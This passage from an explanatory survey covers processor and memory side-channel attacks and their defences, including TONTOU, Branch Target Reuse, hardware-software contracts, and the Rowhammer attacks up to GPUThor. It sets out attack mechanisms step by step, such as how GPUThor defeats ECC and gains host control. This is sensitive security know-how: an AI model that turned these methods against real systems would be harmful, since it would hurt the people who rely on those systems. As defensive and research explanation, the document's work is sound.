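On Intel processors, the interrupt handler's own branches change the history, so the attacker doesn't need Inception. If the same interrupt occurs before a training jump and before the victim's jump, the two jumps have similar histories, and the processor may use the training jump's prediction for the victim's jump. On Raptor Lake, an older Intel processor with the same hardware setting as Arrow Lake, the researchers saw no wrong predictions. They suspect Intel implemented the setting differently in the two generations.

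The zero for Zen 4 does not rule out an attack. Inception usually leaves the top entry of the buffer unchanged on Zen 4, but Trujillo and Yan later found a way around this limit. Their method requires a particular kind of instruction in the interrupt handler, and they did not establish whether the handler contains one.

### Three manufacturers, three replies

The researchers informed AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026 and Arm on 21 April. AMD planned to change the Linux kernel, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that two AMD engineers wrote the fix, dated 2 June. If an interrupt arrives during Safe RET, the kernel now adjusts the registers as though the sequence had already finished, so the processor never executes the vulnerable return.

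AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* attributes the problem to Linux's implementation of Safe RET. That is reasonable as far as the repair goes, since a change to Linux was enough. But AMD had chosen Safe RET as its answer to Inception, and its processors allow the attack to plant false predictions. The notice also mentions a demonstration on Zen 1 that the paper does not describe.

Intel confirmed the behaviour and paid the researchers a bonus, but did not think a repair was necessary because practical exploitability "depends on many factors". It considers the attack a case of Branch History Injection and similar problems that its guidance already covers. Intel's August notice, *TONTOU* (2026), states that the company has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors and plans no further guidance.

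Intel is right that the paper contains no complete attack on its chips. For the Intel tests, the researchers wrote the vulnerable kernel code themselves and lengthened the gap by having the kernel copy 8,192 bytes. A real attacker would need to find a gadget at a place the kernel already jumps to, and a jump during which the attacker controls the right registers. Trujillo and Yan reply that earlier researchers have found both in Linux. They also note that Intel's guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences do not prevent the attack.

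Arm classed the attack as "passive leakage", which it does not "actively protect" against. The practical risk on Arm processors is unknown because the researchers had not tested any.

On AMD, the kernel can clean the return stack buffer again when the interrupt ends. On Intel, clearing the branch history after every interrupt might make matters worse, because the attack needs only the same history both times, whatever that history is, and clearing it would make it the same every time. Newer Intel processors have the history barrier that Intel introduced after Training Solo, which should stop the attack, according to the barrier's description. Blocking interrupts throughout the kernel would make the whole computer less responsive.

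### Branch Target Reuse

The defences against TONTOU protect the predictor while the kernel's code stays the same. In September 2026, VUSec at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and researchers at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa published an attack that changes the code and leaves the prediction in place. It targets just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate programs into machine code as they run. Browsers use them for JavaScript, and Linux has one for classic BPF.

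The attacker has the kernel compile a small BPF program and runs it, so that the processor records a prediction for the jump to its first instruction. The attacker then removes that program and installs another with a different layout in the same memory. The processor discards the old instructions but may keep the old prediction. If it does, it briefly starts running the new program from the wrong place at the next jump.

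Because x86 instructions vary in length, a processor that starts in the middle of one can interpret its bytes as different instructions. The second program contains four-byte numbers that the kernel treats as harmless data, but the attacker has chosen them to form a gadget when read this way. Linux has an optional setting that disguises the numbers, but the researchers bypassed it by hiding their instructions in jump distances.

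The attack leaked 8 bytes per second on Intel processors, according to VUSec. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives expected rates of 5.7 and 5.4 KB/s for two Intel designs, but VUSec's figure better fits its researchers' description of the attack. They say they needed to leak only a small amount of data because they followed the kernel's internal pointers to a process that held the administrator's password hash. IlSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux* reports that recovering the hash took an average of three minutes on one of these designs and five on the other, which is enough time to leak 1,440 and 2,400 bytes at 8 bytes per second.

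The researchers observed the stale predictions on all the Intel, AMD and Arm processors they tested, but built a complete attack only for Linux on Intel. As Linuxiac notes, the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. Forbidding ordinary users to load eBPF programs doesn't help, because many programs, including Chrome and Docker, rely on classic BPF. The researchers found the attack feasible in Firefox, at an estimated rate of tens of bytes per second, but did not build a full exploit. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, they could jump past a safety mask, but the system's own activity wiped the predictions before they could use them.

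The hardware manufacturers replied that processors already provide ways to clear predictions and that software should use them. Linux now issues the predictor barrier on all cores when a new BPF program reuses an old one's memory, and it tries to avoid such reuse. According to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, these changes went into the kernel in July, two months before the public announcement. Oracle is randomising where GraalVM places its compiled code. Mozilla evaluated the barrier for Firefox but prioritised site isolation.

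### Spectre on RISC-V chips

RISC-V is an open architecture that any company can use to design a processor, but RISC-V chips with out-of-order execution have only recently gone on sale. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany and KU Leuven in Belgium tested two such designs, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910/C920. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that both were vulnerable to all four Spectre branches of Canella and colleagues' tree. On the C910, the researchers read arbitrary kernel memory at 338 bytes per second.

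The result is not surprising, since Kocher and colleagues had already found Spectre in every speculative processor they tested in 2018. It is more worrying that the C910 leaked kernel memory years after other manufacturers had introduced defences. Those defences don't transfer directly, because RISC-V designs differ greatly from one another and software has no standard way to detect how a given chip behaves internally. Linux has accepted some patches, and both companies are working on the problem.

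### What the repairs cost

How much the repairs slow a computer depends on the processor and the program. In their 2022 paper *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek compared several generations of Intel and AMD processors. For programs that make heavy use of the operating system, the slowdown had fallen by as much as a factor of ten, to about 3% on the newest processors, because hardware changes had replaced the software repairs that slowed programs most. A JavaScript benchmark still ran about 20% slower, because the defences against variants 1 and 4 had not become much faster. Virtual machines and programs that mainly calculate showed no significant slowdown on any of the processors.

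Later attacks made some computers slower again. The table gives measurements from the researchers who discovered them.

| Repair | Processors | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Against Retbleed (2022) | Affected AMD models | 14% |
| Against Retbleed (2022) | Affected Intel models | 39% |
| Clearing all predictions, against Inception (2023) | AMD, depending on the generation | 93.1% to 216.9% |
| Microcode against Branch Privilege Injection (2025) | Intel Alder Lake | up to 2.7% |
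| Software alternatives to that microcode (2025) | Intel, depending on the generation | 1.6% to 8.3% |

These figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be added together or compared precisely. The Retbleed repairs applied mostly to older processors, which the first round of repairs had already slowed the most.

Clearing all predictions can slow a task by 216.9%, making it take more than three times as long, which helps explain why the defences have so many gaps. Safe RET causes a much smaller slowdown because it replaces only the prediction that the next return will use, but it leaves the two-instruction gap that TONTOU exploits. Engineers try to limit the barrier to moments when an attacker could benefit. VMScape, for example, reports "minimal performance impact in common scenarios" from clearing the predictor selectively. This approach depends on engineers correctly identifying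 every such moment.

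## Processor designs that try to remove the leak

Most fixes for Spectre block one way of steering the processor, which can still leak in other ways. Researchers have therefore also designed processors whose discarded instructions should leave nothing for an attacker to read. Some designs hide the traces left in the cache, and others stop the secret from producing traces at all.

### Hiding changes to the cache

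*InvisiSpec* (Yan, Choi and colleagues, 2018) proposed keeping speculative reads out of the caches. The design sends the data straight to the core and leaves the caches unchanged. Once the processor knows that the program needs the read, it requests the data again, and this time the cache keeps a copy. In the variant 1 example, the processor would still read position 339,968 of array2, but the attacker would find all 256 lines slow to read afterwards.

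The second request takes time. According to the abstract of *InvisiSpec*, the design slowed simulated programs by 21% when it defended only against Spectre, and by 72% when it also covered possible future attacks through other kinds of speculation. Barrier instructions slowed them by 74% and 208% in the same two cases. These figures are as first published, and Yan and colleagues' *Correction* followed in 2019. Results from other simulations vary widely. *MuonTrap* (2019) gives a slowdown of 9.7% for the Spectre-only version, while *Efficient invisible speculative execution through selective delay and value prediction* gives 46% for InvisiSpec and 11% for its own design, delay-on-miss. Delay-on-miss lets a speculative read go ahead only if the data is already in the closest cache. Otherwise the read waits, and the processor guesses the value so that it can continue working.

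Even a good design can leak if somebody implements it wrongly. *AMuLeT* (2025), which describes a tool for testing such designs automatically, reports a bug in the implementation of InvisiSpec. A discarded read could push another line out of the closest cache, and the address it had read determined which line. An attacker could therefore look for the missing line instead of a new one.

### Speculative interference

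Behnia, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Speculative Interference Attacks*, found a more basic problem. Discarded instructions can delay instructions that the processor keeps, and those may change the cache openly. Three of InvisiSpec's designers were among the authors, as were several Intel engineers. Against delay-on-miss, the attack works like this:

1. After a wrong prediction, the processor reads a secret bit and uses it to choose between two addresses. The data at the first is in the closest cache, and the data at the second isn't.
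2. If the bit is 0, the data arrives at once and more discarded instructions start to run. If the bit is 1, the read has to wait, and so do the instructions that need its result.
3. If they run, these instructions compete for circuits inside the core with older instructions, which come before the branch in the program and which the processor will keep.
4. The older instructions include two permitted reads, X and Y. Normally the processor performs X first, but the competition delays X long enough for Y to overtake it.
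5. The cache keeps a record of the order so that it can decide which line to discard next. If X and Y share the same part of the cache, the attacker can load another line there and see which of the two has gone.

InvisiSpec and delay-on-miss don't hide X and Y, because the program really needs them. Behnia and colleagues built three versions of the attack on a real machine, each using a different part of the core, and the attacker could read the result from another core. The experiments showed that the interference is strong enough to exploit, but they didn't break a finished chip with InvisiSpec, because commercial machines don't have it. The researchers expected the problem to be hard to fix because so many circuits inside a core can cause a delay.

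### Stopping the secret instead of the trace

Speculative Taint Tracking (STT), a design from 2019, lets the processor read a secret speculatively but restricts how the secret can be used. As *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) explains, the processor marks, or taints, any value that a speculative read returns and anything computed from it. Harmless operations such as addition can go ahead with tainted values, but any instruction that might reveal its inputs, such as a read whose address depends on a tainted value, has to wait. The processor removes the taint once it has confirmed the predictions that led to the read.

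In the variant 1 example, the processor reads the byte 83 and taints it. It may multiply 83 by 4,096, but it can't request that position of array2 until it finishes the bounds check. The check fails, so the processor discards this work before the second read starts. The interference attack also fails, at step 1, because the address of the second read depends on the secret bit.

STT does not protect a secret that the program has already read non-speculatively. For example, the victim's code might read array1[x] before the bounds check and use the result after it. That read isn't speculative, so its value has no taint, and a wrong prediction can still leak it.

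### Hardware-software contracts

InvisiSpec and STT are both meant to make speculation safe, but they protect different things. Guarnieri and colleagues developed hardware-software contracts to state the difference exactly. A contract lists what an observer may learn when a program runs, and the hardware must reveal nothing more.

Let C(p, s) be the contract's list for program p when it starts in state s, where the state is the contents of memory and the registers. Let H(p, s) be everything the attacker can observe in the hardware during the same run. The hardware satisfies the contract if, for every program p and every two starting states s and t,

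    C(p, s) = C(p, t)  implies  H(p, s) = H(p, t)

In other words, if two runs look alike under the contract, they must also look alike to the attacker.

Two runs of the variant 1 code, with x = 4,000 and an array of 16 items, differ only in the secret byte at address 5,000, which is 83 in run A and 84 in run B. One possible contract lists each instruction the program executes and each memory address it uses, but only on the path the program really takes. In both runs the program reads the array's length, fails the check and skips the two reads, so the lists are identical. On an ordinary speculative processor, however, run A leaves line 83 of array2 in the cache and run B leaves line 84. The attacker can tell the runs apart, so the processor violates the contract.

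A weaker contract also lists the addresses used on wrongly predicted paths. Run A's list now includes position 339,968 of array2, and run B's includes 344,064. Because the lists differ, the contract guarantees nothing about this pair of runs. The processor satisfies the contract, but the programmer now has to keep the secret out of the discarded instructions.

Guarnieri and colleagues proved which designs satisfy which contracts. The more a contract lists, the less it protects.

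| What the contract lists | Designs that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and addresses on the real path | A processor without speculation |
| The same, plus every value read from memory on the real path | STT, and a processor that delays all speculative reads |
| Instructions and addresses on both the real and the wrongly predicted paths | All of these, and an ordinary speculative processor |

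The contract in the second row suits browsers, where a script must not obtain any data from outside its own area of memory. It does little for cryptographic software, which has to read its own keys and therefore puts them on the list. Even on a processor with STT, such software still needs barriers or other checks. Guarnieri and colleagues say that designs like InvisiSpec probably fail to satisfy even this contract, and they cite the interference attacks as confirmation.

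Before Spectre, many developers of cryptographic software relied on the contract in the first row without writing it down, and some used tools to prove that their programs were secure under it. Even programs with correct proofs could leak secrets, because real processors did not satisfy the contract.

The new proofs have a similar limit, since each covers only the observations written into its model. Guarnieri and colleagues modelled a processor that runs one thread and speculates only on yes-or-no branches. The attacker in their model sees the state of the caches and predictors and some of the reorder buffer, but not the data in them. They state that their theorems may not hold for Spectre variant 4 or the data sampling attacks, although they describe how to extend the contracts to cover more kinds of speculation.

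### Testing real chips against a contract

Writing a useful contract for a chip requires knowing the chip's shortcuts. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that divides by 0 or 1 in one clock cycle and by any other number in 32. A contract that lists only the number being divided is false for this chip, because 0 ÷ 0 and 0 ÷ 42 take different times even though that number is the same. Listing the divisor makes the contract true but stricter on programmers than necessary, since the time reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1.

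Outsiders can't inspect Intel's or AMD's designs, but they can test the chips for contract violations. Revizor, a tool from 2022, runs short test programs on a real processor with inputs that are indistinguishable under the contract, as in runs A and B above. If the processor's traces differ, the chip has leaked something that the contract doesn't allow, and a researcher can look for the cause. Nobody has to specify an attack in advance. Reineke reports that Revizor can find Spectre and data sampling leaks automatically.

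Later versions speed up the search by discarding programs that cause no visible speculation and constructing matching inputs directly. They found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, and a version focused on faults found three more vulnerabilities. In 2025, *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* extended the method to the boundaries between programs, the kernel and virtual machines. The method also helped uncover AMD's Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of leaks made public that year.

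Testing can't prove that a chip satisfies its contract, because it covers only a tiny share of possible programs and inputs. Proof requires access to the design. Researchers have verified some simple open processors. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) presents one method, which Reineke says has handled a small out-of-order design. He adds that the methods don't yet scale to complex commercial processors, and that even the manufacturers probably couldn't apply them to their own chips.

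### An instruction that holds back one value

A smaller change is to let software tell the processor which values to protect. Davoli, Bognar and colleagues (2026), in *dfence*, proposed an instruction for this in August. It holds back the value in one register until that value is no longer speculative:

    if (x < array1_size)
        v = array1[x];
        dfence v;
        y = array2[v * 4096];

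The second read needs v, so it can't start until the check has finished. Unlike an ordinary barrier, dfence lets the processor continue with instructions that don't use v. It also works against variant 4, in which a read runs ahead of an earlier write. The processor can detect this, which software can't do.

Davoli and colleagues added dfence to Proteus, a RISC-V processor that they ran in simulation, and tested it on seven cryptographic programs. They compared it with full barriers and with a combination of two existing defences: the program keeps a record of mispredicted branches to mask sensitive values, and the processor switches off the speculation that variant 4 exploits.

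| Protection | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| dfence | −0.23% | 1.76% |
| Full barriers | 1.67% | 4.39% |
| Masking, with variant 4 speculation switched off | 13.53% | 59.72% |

The negative figure means the programs ran slightly faster on average, perhaps because the processor did less work on instructions it later discarded. The version of dfence in the table increased the chip's area by 2.5%, and a simpler version that was almost as fast increased it by 0.2%.

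The researchers also ran each of 80 short test programs twice, with a different secret each time. Of the 40 programs without proper protection, 20 leaked. There were no leaks from the 40 that used dfence or a barrier correctly.

Full barriers slowed the same programs by only 1.67%, so much of the gain seems to come from knowing where to put the protection. Davoli and colleagues used a checker that rejects a program if a value that might be secret could leak during speculation. The checker relies on programmers to label their secrets, which is normal in cryptography but rare elsewhere. Another group designed a similar instruction and had a compiler insert it around reads and writes without relying on such labels. The most cautious setting slowed programs by more than 100%, and the group concluded that nobody could use the instruction both correctly and efficiently. Davoli and colleagues disagree,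 but they haven't tested dfence on a browser or a kernel.

The security proof for dfence again depends on its model, which assumes that other defences stop variant 2 and attacks on return prediction. The model leaves out power consumption, changes in the processor's clock speed and attacks on circuits that fetch data early by following addresses stored in memory.

### What manufacturers have adopted

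Commercial processors have hardware fixes for Meltdown and some separation between the predictions of different programs, but no full contract. The nearest thing to one is a mode, offered by Arm and Intel, in which listed instructions take the same time whatever data they process. A RISC-V extension provides a similar guarantee without a special mode. A programmer can use these instructions on a secret without revealing it through their timing. But Reineke points out that the guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation, so they would not prevent Spectre.

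Cost is one obstacle to going further. Davoli and colleagues write that taint tracking often requires extensive changes that make a processor more complex and expensive.

The proposals differ in how well they work with existing programs. A processor with a stronger contract can run old programs without changes, and any program that was secure under a weaker contract stays secure. An instruction like dfence protects only software that uses it, so programmers have to update their code, and users have to buy new processors that support it. *SoK*, a survey of software defences against Spectre by Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues, concentrates on software partly because hardware takes so long to design and replace. A published contract would also restrict future designs. Manufacturers can now add any shortcut that leaves a program's results unchanged, but under a contract they would have to show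 that it reveals nothing new.

Guarnieri and colleagues hoped that manufacturers would publish contracts for their processors so that programmers could check their software without seeing the designs. Six years later, Reineke writes that manufacturers still don't publish enough detail to guarantee security, and that building a fast, complex processor that provably satisfies a useful contract is an open problem.

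## Repairs to Rowhammer and the attacks that got past them

The surest repair for Rowhammer would be memory cells that don't disturb each other, but Kim and colleagues warned in 2014 that the problem could come back whenever manufacturers moved to smaller cells. They also considered replacing weak cells with spares, but in two of the three modules they studied most closely, nearly every row had at least one weak cell. Most repairs therefore leave the cells as they are and try to refresh or correct the data in time.

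### Refreshing more often

The quickest repair is to refresh every row more often, which gives an attacker less time. A manufacturer can deliver it without new hardware, in an update to a computer's built-in software. It works only if the attacker can't reach the hammer threshold before the next refresh.

In 2014, preventing Rowhammer by refreshing memory more often already required a large change. Halving the refresh period from 64 to 32 milliseconds still left time for 640,000 activations, more than four times the lowest threshold that Kim and colleagues measured. One of their modules needed a period of 8.2 milliseconds, which would have raised the share of time that memory spent on refreshes from 1.4–4.5% to 11–35%.

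By 2020 the lowest measured threshold was 9,600 activations, which take about 0.58 milliseconds, so the controller would have to refresh each row about 110 times every 64 milliseconds instead of once. If each refresh took as long as it did in 2014, this would take at least 1.4% × 110 = 154% of the memory's time. Faster refresh can still stop an attack that needs most of the refresh period, but it can't protect the weakest chips from the most efficient attacks.

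### Error-correcting code

Servers often use memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores 8 extra bits for every 64 bits of data. The extra bits record whether certain overlapping groups of bits contain an odd or an even number of 1s. If one bit flips, the pattern of groups that no longer match shows which bit it was, and the memory controller flips it back. If two bits flip, the controller can detect the error but can't locate it. Engineers call this SECDED, for "single error correction, double error detection".

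Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip somewhere else. The controller then "corrects" a fourth bit that was already right and passes on the damaged data as good.

SECDED works well when errors are rare and independent, like those caused by stray particles hitting a chip, but the errors in a Rowhammer attack are neither. In the worst of the three modules, Kim and colleagues found about 9.7 million 64-bit words with one vulnerable cell, 181,856 with two and 2,266 with three or more. Fewer than 2% of the affected words had enough vulnerable cells to defeat the code, but an attacker needs to find only one such word.

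An attacker must find a word with three weak cells without first causing a double error, which may crash the machine. ECCploit, an attack announced in 2018 and published in 2019, did this on DDR3 servers by looking for the weak cells one at a time. On those machines, a read took measurably longer when the controller had corrected a bit. Most cells flip in only one direction, so the attacker could also protect a weak cell by storing the value it would flip to. With all but one of a word's cells protected this way, hammering caused at most one error, which the controller corrected, and the delay revealed it. Once the attacker had found three weak cells in the same word, they left all three unprotected and hammered again.

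ECC therefore gave the attacker the signal needed to get past it. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *GPUThor* that other researchers have since exploited DDR4 modules with ECC and DDR5 chips with built-in ECC. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* points out that nobody designed these codes as a security measure. It adds that encrypting memory is not a valuable defence either, unless the system can also detect changes to the data.

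### PARA: refreshing neighbours at random

Kim and colleagues proposed a defence called PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation). Each time the memory controller closes a row, it has a small chance of refreshing one of the row's neighbours. An ordinary program rarely triggers a refresh, but an attacker who opens a row a hundred thousand times will almost certainly trigger many.

Let p be the chance that one activation leads to a refresh of a given neighbour, and let N be the number of activations needed to flip a bit there. The attack succeeds only if all N activations miss the neighbour. The choices are independent, so the chance of this is

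    (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, and N = 100,000, the result is 1.9 × 10^-22. An attacker who tried once in every refresh period for a year would make about 490 million attempts, with a total chance of success of about 9.4 × 10^-14. (Kim and colleagues write p/2 where this formula has p, because their p covers both neighbours together.)

The same p does not protect a chip with a lower threshold. If N is 9,600, the chance that no activation triggers a refresh of the victim row is 0.8%. Each attempt takes less than a millisecond, so the attacker would probably succeed in well under a second. To restore the original protection, the controller has to refresh more often. The necessary p is roughly proportional to 1/N, so halving the threshold doubles the necessary p.

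| Activations needed to flip a bit (N) | Chance of refreshing each neighbour (p) | Extra activations, for two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.1% |
| 9,600 | about 1 in 190 | about 1% |
| 1,000 (hypothetical) | about 1 in 20 | about 10% |

In every row of the table, the attacker's chance of success is 1.9 × 10^-22 per attempt. In simulations of 29 programs, Kim and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 0.197% and a worst case of 0.745%. They allowed for up to ten neighbours per memory row, because manufacturers replace faulty rows with spares elsewhere on the chip and the spares have neighbours of their own.

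PARA needs no counters, and an attacker can't predict its random choices. But the controller has to know which rows are physically adjacent, and manufacturers did not publish this. PARA also assumes that damage depends on the number of activations. A RowPress attack may use only about 900 activations in a refresh period, and with p = 0.0005 there would be a 64% chance that none of them triggers a refresh of a given neighbour.

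### Target Row Refresh and its small memory

Target Row Refresh (TRR), which manufacturers have built into memory chips since DDR4, is meant to refresh only the rows in danger. The chip keeps a short list of rows that programs have opened often. When it receives a normal refresh command, it can use some of the time to refresh the neighbours of a row on the list. The information about which rows are adjacent is stored in the chip, so the memory controller doesn't need it.

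A counter for every row looked impractical at first, and Kim and colleagues rejected the idea because a system may have millions of rows. They also tried approximate methods that share counters between rows, but these raised false alarms about many rows at once and led to a flood of refreshes. Tracking only a short list of rows takes little hardware, but it is safe only if the dangerous rows are on the list when the chip acts.

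TRRespass, published in 2020, exploited the list's limited length. The attacker opens more rows in turn than the list can hold, using some as decoys to fill it. Some aggressor rows therefore go unrecorded, and their victims get no extra refresh.

Decoys use up activations, so the falling thresholds helped the attacker. The 1.28 million activations in a refresh period were enough to hammer at most nine rows at the 2014 threshold of 139,000, but they are enough for 128 rows at 10,000 per aggressor, the threshold in the weakest newer DDR4 chips.

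Blacksmith, which followed in 2021, opened the aggressors more often than the decoys and varied the timing and order. It flipped bits on a wider range of chips than TRRespass had, with up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte according to Lin and colleagues. Blacksmith works because TRR samples at certain moments, so an attacker can open the aggressors heavily between those moments and switch to decoys when a sample is due.

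Half-Double, an attack that Google researchers published in 2021, used TRR's own refreshes to disturb the victim row. Suppose rows 1, 2 and 3 are adjacent and row 3 is the victim. The attacker opens row 1 very often and row 2 only occasionally. TRR detects the activity in row 1 and refreshes row 2 to protect it. Each refresh opens row 2 and so disturbs row 3 a little more. Designers had assumed that only an aggressor's immediate neighbours needed protection.

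All these attacks require working out how a particular chip's TRR behaves, because manufacturers keep the details secret. That takes skill and special equipment, but somebody has to do it only once for each design. Google describes the randomness in current TRR as insufficient, so an analyst who understands the mechanism can write a pattern of accesses that avoids it. PARA does not have this weakness, since knowing how it works doesn't help an attacker predict its next choice.

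### Phoenix: the improved TRR in DDR5

DDR5, the successor to DDR4, resisted the existing attacks much better, and for a while it was unclear why. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, reverse-engineered its TRR and found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals. To hit them, an attack has to stay synchronised with thousands of refresh commands, which earlier techniques could not do.

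When the Phoenix attack program detects that it has missed a refresh command, it shifts its pattern to realign with the refreshes. The attack flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules tested, which came from SK Hynix. It gained full control of a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. According to Google, which supported the research, the computer had a recent AMD Zen processor.

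The result of fifteen out of fifteen is clear for SK Hynix, but it can't be used to estimate results for other manufacturers, whose TRR may work differently. Researchers found the blind spots using custom circuit boards that send exact commands to a memory module and record its responses. Google had commissioned these boards and published the designs, so other groups can repeat the work on other modules.

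Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix on the tested machines and slowed programs by about 8.4%. Owners of existing computers can do this without buying new memory, but it only disrupts the current version of the attack.

### Graphics memory, from GPUHammer to GPUThor

Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for AI, usually have their own memory, and many workstation models use a type called GDDR6. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in GDDR6, on an Nvidia RTX A6000 and despite its TRR. They used the flips to damage another user's AI model on a shared GPU.

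GPUHammer caused only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte, and switching on ECC, which is optional on this GPU, corrected them. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), Nvidia said the GPUHammer researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". This was true of GPUHammer, but as general advice it relied on nobody finding a way to flip many more bits.

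Three more attacks appeared in April 2026. GDDRHammer and GeForge changed entries in the GPU's page tables to gain access to the main processor's memory. Both worked only with the IOMMU off. This unit limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and it is off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The third attack, GPUBreach, gained full control of the computer even with the IOMMU on. ECC still stopped all three attacks.

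| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 |

The first number may be so small because GPUHammer only just reached the number of activations needed to flip bits. GDDR6 memory refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, using a command about every 1.9 microseconds, so a refresh period has about 16,800 intervals. GPUHammer opened its aggressor row once per interval and spent the rest of the time on decoys, which gave it about 16,800 activations per refresh period. The lowest thresholds on the four GPU models in the GPUThor tests were between 12,300 and 15,800 activations.

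The obvious improvement is to open the aggressor row more often, as Blacksmith does. But unlike ordinary processors, GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and merge requests from one warp to the same row into a single activation. Lin and colleagues discovered this by timing the requests, and got around it by sending each request from a different warp and to a different part of the row.

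They also needed to know when TRR acts, so they took a bit they could already flip and stretched the pattern over more and more intervals to see when the bit stopped flipping. The bit flipped reliably only when the pattern's length divided evenly into 72 intervals, and hardly ever when the pattern was longer than 36. They concluded that TRR probably acts once every 72 intervals, not in every interval as earlier researchers had assumed.

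The final pattern takes six intervals and, under the test settings, has room for 144 accesses, 40 of which go to the aggressor. The last interval contains only decoys, which fill TRR's list. The aggressor gets up to 110,000 activations per refresh period, 6.6 times as many as with GPUHammer.

The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times more flips comes from comparing GPUThor on an RTX A5000, the most vulnerable GPU tested, with GPUHammer's published rate on an A6000. When the researchers ran both attacks on the same GPUs, GPUThor caused between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips. With ECC off, the time to find a useful flip and take over a computer with an A6000 fell from almost 22 hours to about a minute.

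### How GPUThor defeated ECC

There are so many flips that some fall close together. On these GPUs, each byte of ECC protects 16 bytes of data. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each of the four models and found two flips in 387 of these 16-byte blocks and three flips in another two. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the blocks with two flips and both blocks with three.

The GPUThor researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other GPUs from a cloud provider that didn't let them switch it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took over the host computer on all four models with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. Hammering four banks on that GPU caused 94 errors that ECC could detect but not correct, or roughly one per hour, and one triple bit flip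 that ECC wrongly treated as correctable. The Hacker News gives a rate of one uncorrectable error every two hours, based on a day of hammering a single bank.

An uncorrectable error should at least be safe, since the GPU stops all its programs. But Nvidia's driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop them, and in that time they can still use the damaged data. Lin and colleagues turned this delay into an attack:

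1. The attacker finds two weak cells in a block that will hold part of a page table, and works out where the damaged entry will point. Finding suitable cells without triggering the error too early took about four days.
2. A program can't request new memory after the error, so the attacker puts a second page table at the predicted place in advance.
3. The attacker hammers the row and then uses the damaged entry. It points to the second page table, which the attacker can now change.
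4. The attacker's program makes that table point to the main processor's memory and gives itself administrator rights there. This takes less than a millisecond, and the rights remain after the GPU has crashed.

Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. This version of the attack works only if the IOMMU is off. The triple flip allowed a more powerful attack, because the GPU kept running and the researchers could reuse GPUBreach's method, which works with the IOMMU on. But they found only one such flip on the A6000, so the result shows that the attack is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would succeed on other GPUs of the same model.

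An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task. Each uncorrectable error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. If a reset takes 18 minutes, one error an hour means about five and a half hours of lost time a day. The GPU also replaces each damaged row with a spare, and after nine such errors in one bank it runs out of spares and reports itself as defective. Reaching that point took 18 hours, and the researchers point out that a dishonest owner could use the attack to claim a free replacement.

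Nvidia, which had known about GPUThor since April, issued new guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a US network that pools computing power for research, ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself". Nvidia now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and reviewing who shares a GPU. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. This is true of the 10-millisecond version, but the triple-flip version succeeded with the IOMMU on. Monitoring also has gaps, as Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand and that a triple flip does not trigger row replacement.

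The researchers saw no bit flips when they tried the attack on GPUs with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer GPUs with GDDR6. They suspect this is due to differences in TRR and other defences, so these GPUs may be safer, or the attack may need a different pattern to work on them.

### PRAC: counting every row

Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) removes the short list that many of these attacks exploited. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added it to DDR5 in 2024. Each row has its own counter, stored in extra cells alongside its data, which avoids the large separate table that seemed too expensive in 2014. Opening a row adds one to its count. If the count passes a limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which pauses normal work so the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows.

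A bank on an RTX A6000 has about 65,000 rows and TRR's list has 16 places, so the chip can track at most one row in 4,000 at a time. GPUThor depends on choosing which rows those are. Under PRAC, a decoy raises only its own count, so the attacker can't push an aggressor off a list or hide it between two samples, and learning how the mechanism works doesn't help. PARA, which also samples, resists decoys too, but its protection is probabilistic and it makes extra refreshes even when no row is in danger. PRAC refreshes neighbours only after a row has been opened many times.

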